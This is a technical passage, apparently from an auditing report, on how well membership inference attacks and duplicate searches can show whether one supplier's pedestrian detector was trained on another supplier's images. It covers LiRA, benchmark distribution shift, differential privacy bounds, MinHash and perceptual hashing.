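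When Duan and colleagues changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in member texts, the attacks classified the altered texts as non-members, often more confidently than they did real non-members. If image models behave similarly, an assessor who tests Supplier A's original frame may miss the cropped copy that Supplier B used. Duan and colleagues also had trouble finding a suitable second model whose loss they could subtract, because developers who collect data independently often end up with some of the same data. A second pedestrian detector that had also learned from the shared images would have a low loss on them too, so subtracting its loss would remove the trace that the assessor was looking for.

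None of these five attacks was LiRA, which takes too much computation to use on most language models. The poor results could therefore have come from weak attacks. Hayes and colleagues tested this by training more than 4,000 models with the older GPT-2 design, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. In the most realistic setting, each model was trained once on each text, and the amount of text grew in proportion to the model's size.

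LiRA beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size. It ranged from 0.547 for the model with 489 million parameters to 0.699 for the one with 85 million, and it was 0.553 for the largest. This stronger attack still could not reliably tell which records were in the training data, even with 128 reference models trained by the same recipe as the target. Repeating the experiment on one of today's largest language models would require training a comparable model more than a hundred times.

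Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA on a model with 140 million parameters, using a pool of about 14 million texts, half of them members. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were members and 287 were not. A threshold just below those 1,000 scores therefore catches about 1 member in 10,000, with a false-positive rate of about 1 in 24,000. They could not get the model to reproduce any of the 713 members with meaningful probability, so an assessor who looked for verbatim copying would probably miss even those.

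For a 140-million-parameter model and about 524,000 texts, repeated training passes raised the AUC from 0.604 after one pass to 0.944 after three and nearly 1 after thirteen. But a higher AUC does not always mean more power at low false-positive rates. When Hayes and colleagues trained a smaller model twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Power at low false-positive rates did not rise significantly between the first pass and the second, and it fell at the lowest rates.

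### Image models that see each record many times

Developers usually train perception models on the same images many times, so image classifiers are a closer comparison for the two detectors than language models are. In *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA on ResNet50, a standard image network, trained separately on four datasets of small images.

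| Training images | Power at 0.1% false-positive rate | Power at 0.001% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.23% | 0.12% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 6.28% | 2.72% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs in 10 classes) | 8.45% | 2.64% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 37.62% | 23.15% |

These figures are much better than those for language models, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% LiRA still misses more than 91% of the CIFAR-10 members and 62% of the CIFAR-100 members. If an assessor thought there was a 50% chance that Supplier B used a particular image, a negative result at the CIFAR-10 rates would lower that chance only to 48%. Du and colleagues used LiRA's most confident predictions to train better reference models, then repeated the attack. This raised the share of members detected at the same false-positive rate to 9.71% on CIFAR-10 and 45.37% on CIFAR-100.

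CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, which probably explains part of the difference, since each image has more influence on what the model learns about its class. Pretrained networks adapted to small new datasets show a similar pattern. In *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025), LiRA's median power at a 0.1% false-positive rate was 84% with 8 training images per class, 54% with 16 and 39% with 32. ML-Leaks, an attack that needs only one reference model, reached 7%, 1% and almost zero. A pedestrian detector may learn from hundreds of thousands of pedestrians, so the power of these attacks against it could well be far lower than with 32 images per class.

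Good training practice lowers the power further. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers had overstated LiRA's effectiveness on image models. LiRA's advantage shrinks when developers use standard methods against overfitting (learning quirks of the training records instead of the general pattern) or start from a pretrained network, and neither reduces the model's accuracy. A competent supplier would do both for reasons unrelated to privacy.

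There appears to be no measurement from 2025 or 2026 of the power of membership inference on object detectors or driving data. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* lists membership inference among the threats to a vehicle's vision system and describes how it works, but gives no measured power. The classifier figures do not apply directly to detectors, because a detector outputs many boxes per image, each with a position and a confidence, and the assessor has to decide how to combine them into one score. Until someone measures the power on detectors with known training data, an assessor who uses a classifier's 8% or 38% in an upper bound is guessing.

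In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a small number of models to imitate the target closely, and report better results than earlier attacks with less than 5% of the computation. This reduction could let more assessors measure an attack's power themselves, but it would not supply the missing details of Supplier B's training.

### Which records the attacks miss

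Typical records are hard to detect because a model does nearly as well on them without having seen them. For example, a detector learns the same thing from thousands of other images as from the woman on the pavement, so LiRA's two curves for her image almost coincide. In experiments by Hayes and colleagues, the members that LiRA identified most reliably tended to be longer texts and texts with distinctive, uncommon words. An attack may therefore find the mattress but miss most of the ordinary footage, which is most of what two suppliers could share.

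The order of training also affects detection. Hayes and colleagues found that LiRA identified members from late in training more often than members from early on, since later training tends to overwrite the traces of earlier records. Duan and colleagues also got noticeably better results with recently seen members. If Supplier B trained on Supplier A's images in an early round and then on several million frames of its own, A's images helped shape B's detector, but the later frames may have erased most of the traces an assessor could find.

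Evidence on repeated records is mixed. Duan and colleagues found that attacks worked less well on models whose training data had no duplicates. When Hayes and colleagues removed duplicates, the AUC barely fell, from 0.683 to 0.680, but they removed only about 4% of the texts. Extra passes over the whole dataset had a much clearer effect.

Some verdicts also depend on chance. Hayes and colleagues trained 128 models on different random halves of about 16.8 million texts and treated each model in turn as the target. On average, LiRA identified a member with probability 0.543, and this probability typically varied by about 0.14 from one target to another for the same text. Many verdicts could change with the random order of the training batches. If Supplier B had trained the same detector on the same images in another order, the assessor might have got a different verdict for the same frame.

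### A limit on every single-record test

Better attacks cannot always solve the problem, because a developer can train a model in a way that limits every possible attack. The relevant guarantee is differential privacy. Take two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any such pair and any set S of possible models,

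P(model is in S, trained with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(model is in S, trained without it) + δ

The same inequality must hold with the two datasets swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits how far the two probabilities can differ, and δ is a small extra allowance. This δ is unrelated to the margin of an equivalence test.

Now let S be the set of models for which the assessor's test reports the record as a member. The probability on the left is then the test's power, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

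power ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The bound holds however the test works, so it applies to LiRA, to attacks not yet invented, and to an assessor with unlimited computing power and full access to the model's parameters. With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the power is at most about 2.7%, so even the best possible test misses more than 97% of members.

Developers can obtain this guarantee by limiting each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise. The model still learns from the records collectively. Each of Supplier A's 200,000 images could have only a tiny influence on Supplier B's detector, while together they teach it what a pedestrian looks like and pass on any gaps in their coverage. The guarantee applies to one record at a time and weakens quickly for groups, so tests that pool many records may still detect the sharing.

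Most developers do not train with differential privacy, partly because the noise tends to reduce accuracy. A weak guarantee may also rule out very little. With ε = 8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the formula limits the true-positive rate to nearly 300%, which has no effect because a rate cannot exceed 100%. An ordinary model therefore has no mathematical guarantee against a better attack succeeding where LiRA fails.

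### Newer attacks and their comparison sets

Some newer attacks on language models have much higher reported figures. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduces one that needs only the text a model outputs. The assessor gives the model the first half of a document and samples 50 or more continuations. The assessor then measures how much of the real second half each continuation reproduces in matching runs of words, and uses the best match as the score.

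On GPT-4, this attack reached an AUC of 0.84. The presumed members were Wikipedia articles written before 2017, and the non-members were articles written after March 2024. A model can complete an article about an old topic better than one about a new topic, even without having trained on the older article. Hallinan and colleagues built a harder comparison from old and new versions of the same articles, and the AUC for GPT-4 fell to 0.57. On the Pile, where members and non-members come from the same collection, the AUC was 0.53 or 0.54 for the Pythia models, close to what Duan and colleagues had found. The attack doesn't need the model's probabilities and often matches methods that do, but those methods are also weak on well-matched data.

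Its results were better for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a language model to a task. The AUC was between 0.72 and 0.86 for the Tülu family of models, and a plain loss threshold did as well or better. Fine-tuning may leave a stronger trace than the first round of training. But the non-members came from datasets that Tülu's developers had considered and left out, so they may also have differed from the members in style or content.

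*G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs from 0.90 to 0.9998 on three language models with about 1 to 4 billion parameters. The attack slightly changes the target model's parameters in the direction that increases its loss on the record, then measures how far the model's outputs and internal values move. A simple classifier uses the measurements from before and after the change to predict whether the record was in the training data.

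Ranjan and colleagues tested a much easier comparison than Duan and colleagues did. They first fine-tuned each target model on the members to induce strong memorisation. The non-members were questions about events after the model's original training, or questions paired with wrong answers. A model will usually give a wrong answer a lower probability than a right one even if it has trained on neither, so an attack can score well by recognising errors. Min-K%, which was close to guessing on the Pile, reached AUCs of 0.82 to 0.90 on these sets. On one of the models, leaving out every measurement taken after the parameter change that gives the new attack its name lowered its AUC only from 0.960 to 0.950, so most of the separation was present before that change.

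The test portion also held only about 100 non-members per dataset, too few to measure power at a false-positive rate below 1%. The classifier must also first be trained on records already known to be in or out of the target's training data. An assessor with enough such records for Supplier B's detector would already have much of the missing information about its training data.

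## Errors from comparison data that do not match

To set a threshold for membership inference, an assessor needs records that the model certainly never trained on. If 1% of these non-members score above some value, the assessor uses that value as the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. The rate carries over to the suspect records only if the two groups differ in nothing except membership. If they also differ in date, topic or style (a distribution shift), the scores may reflect that difference instead.

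### A benchmark split by date

Developers of large language models seldom disclose their training data, so researchers often use dates to find non-members. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Min-K% attack and WikiMIA, a benchmark for testing such attacks. The non-members in WikiMIA are 394 Wikipedia pages about events after 1 January 2023, which cannot be in the training data of a model trained earlier. The members are 394 event pages from before 2017, which are very probably in the training data of a model trained on Wikipedia. Min-K% reached an average AUC of 0.72 across five models.

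The two groups are also at least six years apart, a flaw shared by Hallinan and colleagues' first test of GPT-4. Min-K% could separate them quite well even on a model trained only on newspapers up to 2022, which would include no text from either group.

### Guessing membership without the model

One way to check a benchmark is to try to tell members from non-members without using the model. If the groups differ only in membership, no method can do better than guessing, and the AUC will be about 0.5.

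Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, tried this with a bag-of-words classifier, which counts how often common words appear and ignores their order. They trained it on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. It beat guessing on all six datasets. Its AUC was 0.99 on WikiMIA, where the most useful words were years.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built similar "blind" attacks for eight datasets and beat the best published result on every one. On WikiMIA, the best attack with access to a model had 43.2% power at a 5% false-positive rate. At the same rate, a blind rule that only checks whether the latest date in a text falls before 2023 had 52.3% power, and a blind word classifier had 94.7%.

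The table combines the two sets of results. Where a cell has two percentages, the first is the power and the second is the false-positive rate. A dash means the researchers reported no result for that dataset.

| Dataset | Word-count AUC, Meeus and colleagues | Best published attack | Blind attack, Das and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.99 | 43.2% at 5% | 94.7% at 5% |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | 0.94 | AUC 0.880 | AUC 0.914 |
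| Project Gutenberg books | 0.997 | 18.8% at 1% | 55.1% at 1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | 0.69 | 5.9% at 1% | 10.6% at 1% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | 0.53 | 2.5% at 1% | 2.7% at 1% |
| ArXivMIA (abstracts) | 0.60 | – | – |
| StackMIA (questions and answers) | 0.61 | – | – |
| Temporal Wikipedia | – | AUC 0.796 | AUC 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | – | AUC 0.745 | AUC 0.753 |
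| LAION-MI (images with captions) | – | 2.5% at 1% | 8.9% at 1% |

Some of these differences would have been hard to foresee. The researchers who assembled the Gutenberg books restricted both groups to books published between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg had changed its standard preface over the years, and its links had changed from ".htm" to ".html". When Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, the word-count AUC fell only to 0.89.

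Image data has the same problem. The LAION-MI researchers machine-translated the non-members' captions into English, and the translations lacked certain characters that appeared in some of the members' captions. Das and colleagues' blind attack used only the captions. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports a check based on simple statistical features. The check found severe shifts in most of the recent text and image benchmarks tested but rated LAION-MI as mostly unaffected, so a dataset can evidently pass one check and fail another.

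When a blind attack scores higher than another attack, the other attack may still detect some membership, but its published score cannot show how much. To measure this, Meeus and colleagues used the Pile's random split into training and test data, as Duan and colleagues had done. Across six of the Pile's sources, older attacks and five newer ones had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.54 on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. Min-K% scored between 0.49 and 0.53, although it had reached 0.67 on WikiMIA with a smaller Pythia model.

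The latest results on matched text are somewhat better. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, matched members and non-members on wording and, where they could, on date and quality, until a word-count classifier did no better than guessing. The best of 18 attacks reached an average AUC of 0.68, partly because curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other text. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the groups, AUCs moved by up to 0.42, most of the difference between guessing and a perfect score.

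### The models that nobody can train

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that careful matching still leaves a more basic problem. Strictly, the false-positive rate for a disputed record is how often the test would report membership for models trained in the same way as the original but without that record. Measuring it would require training many such models. An outsider does not know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and could seldom afford to retrain a large model even once.

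Researchers therefore keep the one model they have and test it on other records. Zhang and colleagues give a small example of how far the false-positive rate measured this way can differ from the actual rate for the disputed record. Suppose that models trained without the disputed record have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 the other half, depending on chance in training. On every other record they were not trained on, their loss is always 1. A test that reports membership when the loss is below 0.5 has an actual false-positive rate of 50% for the disputed record, but the rate measured on the other records is zero.

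This objection is very strong against someone who accuses a developer of using one particular book, but weaker against an assessor who wants to know what fraction of Supplier A's images Supplier B used. To calculate that fraction, the assessor needs the average false-positive rate of B's actual detector over the images that B did not use, and odd behaviour on a single image hardly affects the average. The assessor could measure this rate if well-matched non-members existed.

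Power is harder to measure, because the assessor would need copies of B's detector that had been trained on A's images the way B would have trained them. The assessor could train the finished detector a little further on some of A's images and count how many of those the test flags. But the most recent examples in training tend to leave the strongest traces, so this would probably overstate the test's power for images that B used early on.

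### How a mismatch distorts a negative result

Most of this literature is concerned with false accusations, but mismatched data can also cause an assessor to overlook sharing.

An inflated benchmark overstates a test's power, which makes the upper bound on overlap too low. Suppose an assessor tests 10,000 records at a 5% false-positive rate and gets 500 positives, the number expected by chance. If the assessor assumes the power is 43.2%, the best published figure on WikiMIA, the 95% upper bound on the shared fraction is about 0.9%. If the power on matched data is actually 6%, the bound is about 36%.

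Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining*, measured this kind of inflation on an image classifier. They report a lower bound on the gap between members' and non-members' scores, in standard deviations. With the same model and members, the bound was 0.76 when the non-members were matched images from CIFAR-10 and 1.51 when they were strongly brightened images. If the scores are normally distributed, those gaps correspond to about 6% and 21% power at a 1% false-positive rate.

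The choice of known members also matters. To look for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data, Shi, Ajith and colleagues set their threshold using 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 books first published in 2023. Their test flagged more than half of the excerpts in nearly 90% of the 100 books they examined. The difference in age between the two sets used for the threshold could have produced some of those positives. If a book had tested negative, the power measured on memorised books would have been a poor guide to the chance that the test had missed it, because memorised books are the easiest members to detect.

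Even a small error in the false-positive rate can hide a good deal of sharing. In the earlier audit of 10,000 images, with 5% power and 1% positives, the Rogan-Gladen correction gave a shared fraction of zero because the assessor took the false-positive rate to be 1%. If the rate is really 0.8%, the result is

(0.01 − 0.008) / (0.05 − 0.008) ≈ 4.8%

That is about 476 shared images. The test detects about 24 of them, and the other 76 positives are false. The upper bound rises from 4.1% to about 8.7%.

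To tell 0.8% from 1% with reasonable confidence, the assessor would need roughly 10,000 certain non-members, all well matched to the suspect images.

The false-positive rate on the suspect images is lower than assumed whenever the comparison images are easier for the model. Suppose Supplier A's images come from winter evenings, and the assessor collects non-members by filming the same streets in July. Supplier B's detector has a lower loss on the July images because they are clear, so they look more like members. A threshold set so that only 1% of the July images pass is therefore too strict for the winter images.

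Suppose the scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that with matched data the test would have 5% power at a 1% false-positive rate. If the July images score half a standard deviation too high, only 0.24% of the unshared winter images and 1.6% of the shared ones pass the threshold. If B had used half of the 10,000 images, the assessor would see about 92 positives, fewer than the 100 expected by chance. The assessor would then estimate a negative shared fraction, with an upper bound of about 2%, although the true fraction is 50%.

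If the comparison images are harder than the suspect images, the threshold becomes too lenient, and the extra positives make the overlap look larger than it is. WikiMIA has this kind of mismatch because its comparison texts describe recent events. Overestimating the overlap is the safer mistake for a redundancy argument, provided the assessor does not also estimate the test's power from the same mismatched data.

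### When no comparable data exist

Sometimes the assessor cannot get any data that resembles the relevant data. Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* because people who check whether models were trained on images of child abuse may not legally hold such images. The paper also gives proprietary data as an example. In their main experiments on image classifiers, the researchers removed one class of images from all the data used to build the attack, then tested the attack on that class.

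LiRA did badly because its reference models had never seen the missing class and gave it almost no probability. Any confidence the target model showed in the right answer then looked like a sign of membership, for both members and non-members. On CIFAR-100, grouped into 20 broad classes, LiRA's average power on the missing class was 1.4% at a 1% false-positive rate.

Quantile regression did better, at 3.8%. It trains a single model to predict from an image the score that only 1% of similar non-members would exceed, so the model can reuse what it learned from other classes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, the method's power on the missing classes also stayed around 3.8% when anywhere from 100 to 900 classes were removed.

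In an audit of 10,000 images that finds only the expected number of false positives, 3.8% power gives an upper bound of about 6% on the shared fraction, and 1.4% power gives about 41%. Both bounds assume that the assessor knows the false-positive rate on the missing class. Thaker and colleagues could measure that rate because they had non-members from that class in reserve, which an assessor in the situation they describe would not have.

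Their experiments covered image, text and tabular classifiers but no driving footage. With the two detectors, the assessor has Supplier A's images but not Supplier B's footage. Suppose B filmed in snowy cities, while the assessor trains reference models on public datasets with very little snow. B's detector will do better than the reference models on A's snow scenes whether or not it trained on them, so the test can flag scenes that B never used. If the assessor makes the threshold stricter until these false alarms stop, the test will also miss most of the snow scenes that B did use.

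### Better comparison data and its limits

The cleanest remedy is to split the data at random before training, as was done for the Pile. Das and colleagues also recommend DataComp, a collection of image-text pairs with models trained on random subsets. Researchers can use these splits to measure how well an attack works on those models, but the splits do not provide error rates for Supplier B's detector. If B set aside a random test set of its own, that set would provide non-members matched to B's footage, though not to A's.

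Random splits also tend to leave near-copies of members among the non-members, and removing these near-copies can bring the mismatch back. Meeus and colleagues examined versions of the Pile from which other researchers had removed non-members that overlapped with the training data. Under the stricter of two filters, the word-count AUC rose from about 0.5 to 0.78 for biomedical papers and 0.86 for GitHub code. Even the milder filter gave 0.68 for GitHub, because so much code is copied that mostly unusual files remained. This may be why Duan and colleagues' attacks did fairly well only on GitHub. Removing driving frames that resemble the training data could similarly leave only unusual scenes.

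If there is no random split, an assessor can compare records from just before and just after the end of data collection. Using arXiv papers from February and March 2023, Meeus and colleagues reduced the word-count AUC to 0.53. They caution that a score near 0.5 does not rule out a shift that a better classifier would find. Zhang and colleagues add that the developer may have collected a given source long before the official cutoff date. In that case, none of the papers from the final month would be members, and a negative result on them would not show whether the model had trained on thousands of older ones.

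Another option is to use records the owner held back, such as unpublished drafts of a published article. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes the rest of the internet. A model that never trained on the Harry Potter books will still assign a higher probability to the name "Harry Potter" than to one the author considered and dropped, because many other pages mention Harry Potter. They prefer records planted at random before training, but this can't be done for a detector that is already trained. Synthetic non-members can be made after training, but they have to match the real images closely.

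Supplier A might have unreleased clips that it recorded at the same time as its training images. These would match much better than new footage, as long as A had chosen them at random and kept whole clips together. But if both suppliers bought from the same fleet operator, B may hold the same clips. Counting them as non-members would raise the apparent false-positive rate and hide real sharing.

An assessor can also correct for a mismatch statistically. Yang and colleagues learn from the available non-members how the score depends on an image's content, then predict the scores that non-members resembling the training data would have had. On the brightened images, their corrected bound on the separation was 0.42, compared with 1.51 before correction and 0.76 with matched data. The correction is meant to err low, which is the safe direction for an assessor estimating power. It requires some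 known members, which Supplier B's partial list might provide.

The method has no formal guarantee based on assumptions that an assessor could realistically check. It is least reliable for images unlike any in the comparison set, because their scores have to be extrapolated. An assessor with only July footage would have to extrapolate the scores of every winter evening image in Supplier A's collection.

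## Duplicate search and the partial overlap it misses

Membership inference is hard partly because the assessor has to infer what was in the training data from the model. Where datasets survive, the assessor can compare them directly, without reference models or matched non-members. For the two detectors, the assessor would search Supplier B's listed datasets for the 200,000 images that Supplier A kept.

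Developers run much the same search on their own data to remove repeated records before training. According to *FOLD*, this reduces memorisation, improves generalisation and lowers cost for language models. Most duplicate-search methods and measurements of them come from this kind of deduplication. Each method needs a definition of a match, and even a flawless search will miss a shared record that falls outside that definition.

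### Exact hashes

A hash function turns a file into a short string of fixed length. Identical files always give the same string, and with a cryptographic hash, different files almost never do. The assessor hashes each supplier's files once and looks for strings that appear on both lists. A match is close to proof that both suppliers held the same file.

Finding no matches proves much less. McKeown and Buchanan (2022) point out in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* that changing one bit of a file stops its cryptographic hash from matching, and that saving an image with different encoding settings changes its binary content completely. If Supplier B converted all of its images to another format, an exact search would find no matches even if B had used every image that A kept.

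### MinHash and the detection curve

A search can find edited copies of a text by comparing short runs of words, a technique that the textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* calls shingling. The search lists every run of, say, five consecutive words in each document. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of runs that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one.

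Computing the Jaccard similarity of every pair of documents takes too long, because two collections of 200,000 and 5 million documents form a trillion pairs. MinHash replaces each document with a short signature. A hash function gives every run of words a pseudo-random number, and the program keeps the smallest number in each document. Each distinct run in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. If the run with the smallest number is in both documents, the program keeps the same number for both, and otherwise it keeps different ones. The probability that the two kept numbers agree therefore equals the Jaccard similarity, as Leskovec (2025) notes in lecture slides for a Stanford course on data mining.

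Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each document a signature of 100 numbers. The program divides the signature into b bands of r numbers each, and compares two documents only if they agree on every number in at least one band. This step is called locality-sensitive hashing. If s now stands for the similarity of a pair, one band agrees with probability s^r, and all b bands disagree with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The search therefore compares the pair with probability

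1 − (1 − s^r)^b

| Jaccard similarity | 20 bands of 5 numbers | 32 bands of 4 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 23% |
| 0.4 | 19% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 87% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 99% |
| 0.7 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 20 bands of 5, the search misses almost no pairs with a similarity of 0.8, about half of those at 0.5 and 95% of those at 0.3. Leskovec lists these false negatives as the method's downside. Using more bands with fewer numbers in each catches more of the weaker matches, but the program then has to compare many more unrelated pairs.

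*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical sequence for deduplicating a language model's training data. Exact hashing comes first, then MinHash proposes pairs, and then a stricter filter checks them using edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. A pair that MinHash proposes can still fail the filter. A common cut-off is a Jaccard similarity of 0.80.

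Light editing can bring a copy below that cut-off. If someone changes one word in ten at random, about 59% of the five-word runs survive (0.9⁵), and the Jaccard similarity is 0.59 / (2 − 0.59), or about 0.42. A search with 20 bands of 5 would compare the copy with its original only 23% of the time, and even then the filter would reject the match. Changing one word in 40 takes the similarity just below 0.80.

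Jaccard similarity also misses excerpts. If a 10,000-word page contains the whole of a 1,000-word article, the similarity is only about 0.1, because most of the page's runs are not in the article. The article's containment, the fraction of its runs that appear in the page, is 100%. Beam's developers use containment in a separate check for test questions in the training data, and remove any document that includes at least 30% of a test sample's 13-token runs. Runs this long seldom match by accident, but changing one token in ten leaves only about 25% of them intact.

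### Perceptual hashes and embeddings

Images have no words to compare, so a duplicate search can use perceptual hashes instead. A perceptual hash describes an image's broad appearance in a string of bits, for example by shrinking the image and recording its pattern of light and dark. Two images count as a match if their strings differ in only a few bits. For unrelated images, about half the bits differ.

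In earlier evaluations that McKeown and Buchanan review, JPEG compression had little effect on any of the hashes, so this kind of search should find most re-encoded copies. Mirroring, rotation and cropping had much larger effects. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) tested Facebook's PDQ hash. Removing less than 5% of an image was enough to push the copy past the working threshold, and with about 20% removed, the copy was nearly as far from the original as an unrelated image. A supplier that trims its own car's bonnet from the bottom of every frame could easily remove that much.

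Loosening the threshold brings in false matches, and some hashes produce many of them even at the strictest setting. McKeown and Buchanan found that one hash gave the same string to 5,527 of a million Flickr photographs. Driving footage would probably produce more false matches, since so many frames show a grey road under a pale sky.

Embedding search compares the content of images more than their exact pixels. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, the embedding, so that images with similar content have similar lists. The assessor looks for the nearest neighbours of each of Supplier A's images among Supplier B's. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, searched a second public collection in this way for images resembling CIFAR-10 photographs. They defined a maximum distance for a match but dropped it because the second collection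 might contain nothing that close, and instead took the nearest images of the same class.

A duplicate search needs a maximum distance for counting two images as a match, because every image has a nearest neighbour even if the suppliers share no data. There is no obvious place to set this limit, because one loose enough to match two frames from the same drive may also match images of two crossings in different cities.

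Large embedding searches usually use approximate methods that skip most comparisons and so miss some neighbours. *FOLD* (2026) reports almost perfect recall (the fraction of true matches found) for one such method on text. But it defines true matches as documents that share most of their wording, so a search can have perfect recall by that definition and still miss every paraphrase.

### What escapes in the detector example

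The table shows how the methods apply to copies that Supplier B might hold of one of Supplier A's frames. The entries for embeddings are expected results, because the actual results depend on the network and the distance limit.

| What Supplier B holds | Exact hash | Perceptual hash | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same image file | Match | Match | Match |
| The image saved at a different quality | No match | Usually a match | Match |
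| A cropped version | No match | Often no match | Probably a match |
| A frame from half a second later in the same drive | No match | Depends on how far the scene has moved | Probably a match, along with frames from other drives |
| The same image with new labels | Match, if the hash covers only the image | Match | Match |
| A copy in a dataset that no longer exists | Not searchable | Not searchable | Not searchable |

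Neighbouring video frames could be the most common case of partial overlap. Suppose both suppliers bought footage of the same drive, filmed at 20 frames per second, and each kept one frame per second, with Supplier B's frames falling halfway between Supplier A's. The two sets would have no frames in common. But at 50 km/h the car moves about 7 metres in half a second, so each of B's frames shows much the same street, and often the same pedestrians, as the frame A kept just before it.

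Whether an exact search finds a relabelled copy depends on how the suppliers store their data. If each image and its labels are in one file, new labels change the file's hash and the search misses the copy. If the labels are in a separate file, the search finds the image but does not show whether the two suppliers trained their detectors with the same labels for it.

Missing datasets are harder to allow for, because suppliers acquire data a dataset at a time and the search therefore doesn't miss each shared image independently. Suppose the datasets on Supplier B's list make up 60% of its training images, and the search finds 95% of the shared images in them. If shared images were spread evenly over all of B's data, the power for a single image would be 57%. The formula for a completely clean result would then give an upper bound of 3 shared images among Supplier A's 200,000, at 95% confidence.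 That bound does not hold here, because the formula assumes independent misses. If B once used a public collection that it has since deleted and left off its list, the search misses every image in it, and A may have used all of them.

### When relatives stay in the training data

The near-copies that a search leaves behind would matter little if a model learned nothing much from them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured their effect. A record's near-duplicate family is the set of other records that closely resemble it, such as reprints of a news article. The experiments vary the record and its family separately, which gives four kinds of training set, or "worlds":

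| | Family absent | Family present |
|---|---|---|
| **Record absent** | Neither | Family only |
| **Record present** | Record only | Both |

An ordinary membership test is designed to distinguish a model that saw only the record from one that saw neither the record nor its family. Its false-positive rate comes from models that saw neither, so the rate may not hold for a model that saw only the family.

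Liu and colleagues took 200 news passages with natural near-duplicates and 100 without any from CC-News, a public collection. They fine-tuned 128 copies of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They included the near-duplicates in the training data for half the copies, and included or left out each passage itself at random. They then ran LiRA, the attack based on reference models, with its threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on models trained without the near-duplicates. When the training data contained a passage's near-duplicates but not the passage itself, LiRA wrongly classified the passage as a member 99.7% of the time. For passages without near-duplicates, the false-positive rate stayed close to 1%.

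Deduplication did not solve the problem. The researchers removed every family whose closest member had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.80 to the passage, then retrained the models. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, a simple loss threshold misclassified 92% of absent passages as members if their closest remaining relative had a similarity between 0.50 and 0.70, and 99% if it was between 0.70 and 0.80. For passages whose closest relatives had been removed, the rate was still 66% to 71%, because weaker relatives remained. Such relatives are common. In 40,000 passages, the researchers found 921 families at a similarity of 0.80 and 1,726 at 0.50.

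These are false positives for someone trying to prove that a developer copied one particular article, and Liu and colleagues treat them as such. For an assessor of redundant channels, they can be evidence of partial overlap. The models scored the absent passages like members because they had learned from related passages. A duplicate search with a cut-off of 0.80 would have reported no overlap between the absent passages and the training data, although the training data had changed how the models treated nearly all of them. So if a duplicate search finds nothing but a membership test on the same records is positive, the assessor should not dismiss the positives as errors.

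Raising the detection threshold, the usual remedy for false accusations, would make the test miss more shared data. In the CC-News experiments, raising it to stop passages with only relatives in the training data from testing positive reduced the worst-case false-positive rate from 88% to 5%, but the power to detect a passage with no relatives in the data fell from 34% to zero. The assessor could accidentally set the threshold too high in the same way by using Supplier A's unreleased clips as non-members when Supplier B had trained on neighbouring frames from the same drives.

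The conditions in this experiment favoured detection. The models had just been fine-tuned on a small collection, and the membership test was almost perfect when no relatives were present. Duan and colleagues, by contrast, found that attacks performed close to chance on text that a model had seen once among billions of others. The traces of relatives are probably much fainter in a large model too.

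### Relatives in image classification

In image classifiers, by contrast, adding altered copies of an image to the training data could make the original harder to detect. Liu and colleagues chose 48 target images from CIFAR-10 and added eight altered copies of each to the training data, with the same labels. They then measured how well LiRA could detect whether the exact target was also present, using the "advantage", which is twice the distance between the AUC and 0.5. For the half of the targets that were easiest to detect, the altered copies reduced the advantage from 0.55 to 0.11, equivalent to a fall in AUC from about 0.78 to 0.56. Adding unrelated images of the same class had no measurable effect.

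The explanation is that the relatives had already taught the classifier nearly everything it could learn from the target. Liu and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which each extra copy of a record improves the classifier's score on it by less than the copy before. After k copies, the fraction of the record's original effect that remains is

λ(1 + λ) / ((k + λ)(k + 1 + λ))

where λ is a constant that they estimated from their results at about 3.5. One copy leaves about 64% of the effect and eight leave about 11%. The formula is exact only for identical copies in a simplified learning method, and it fits the measurements moderately well.

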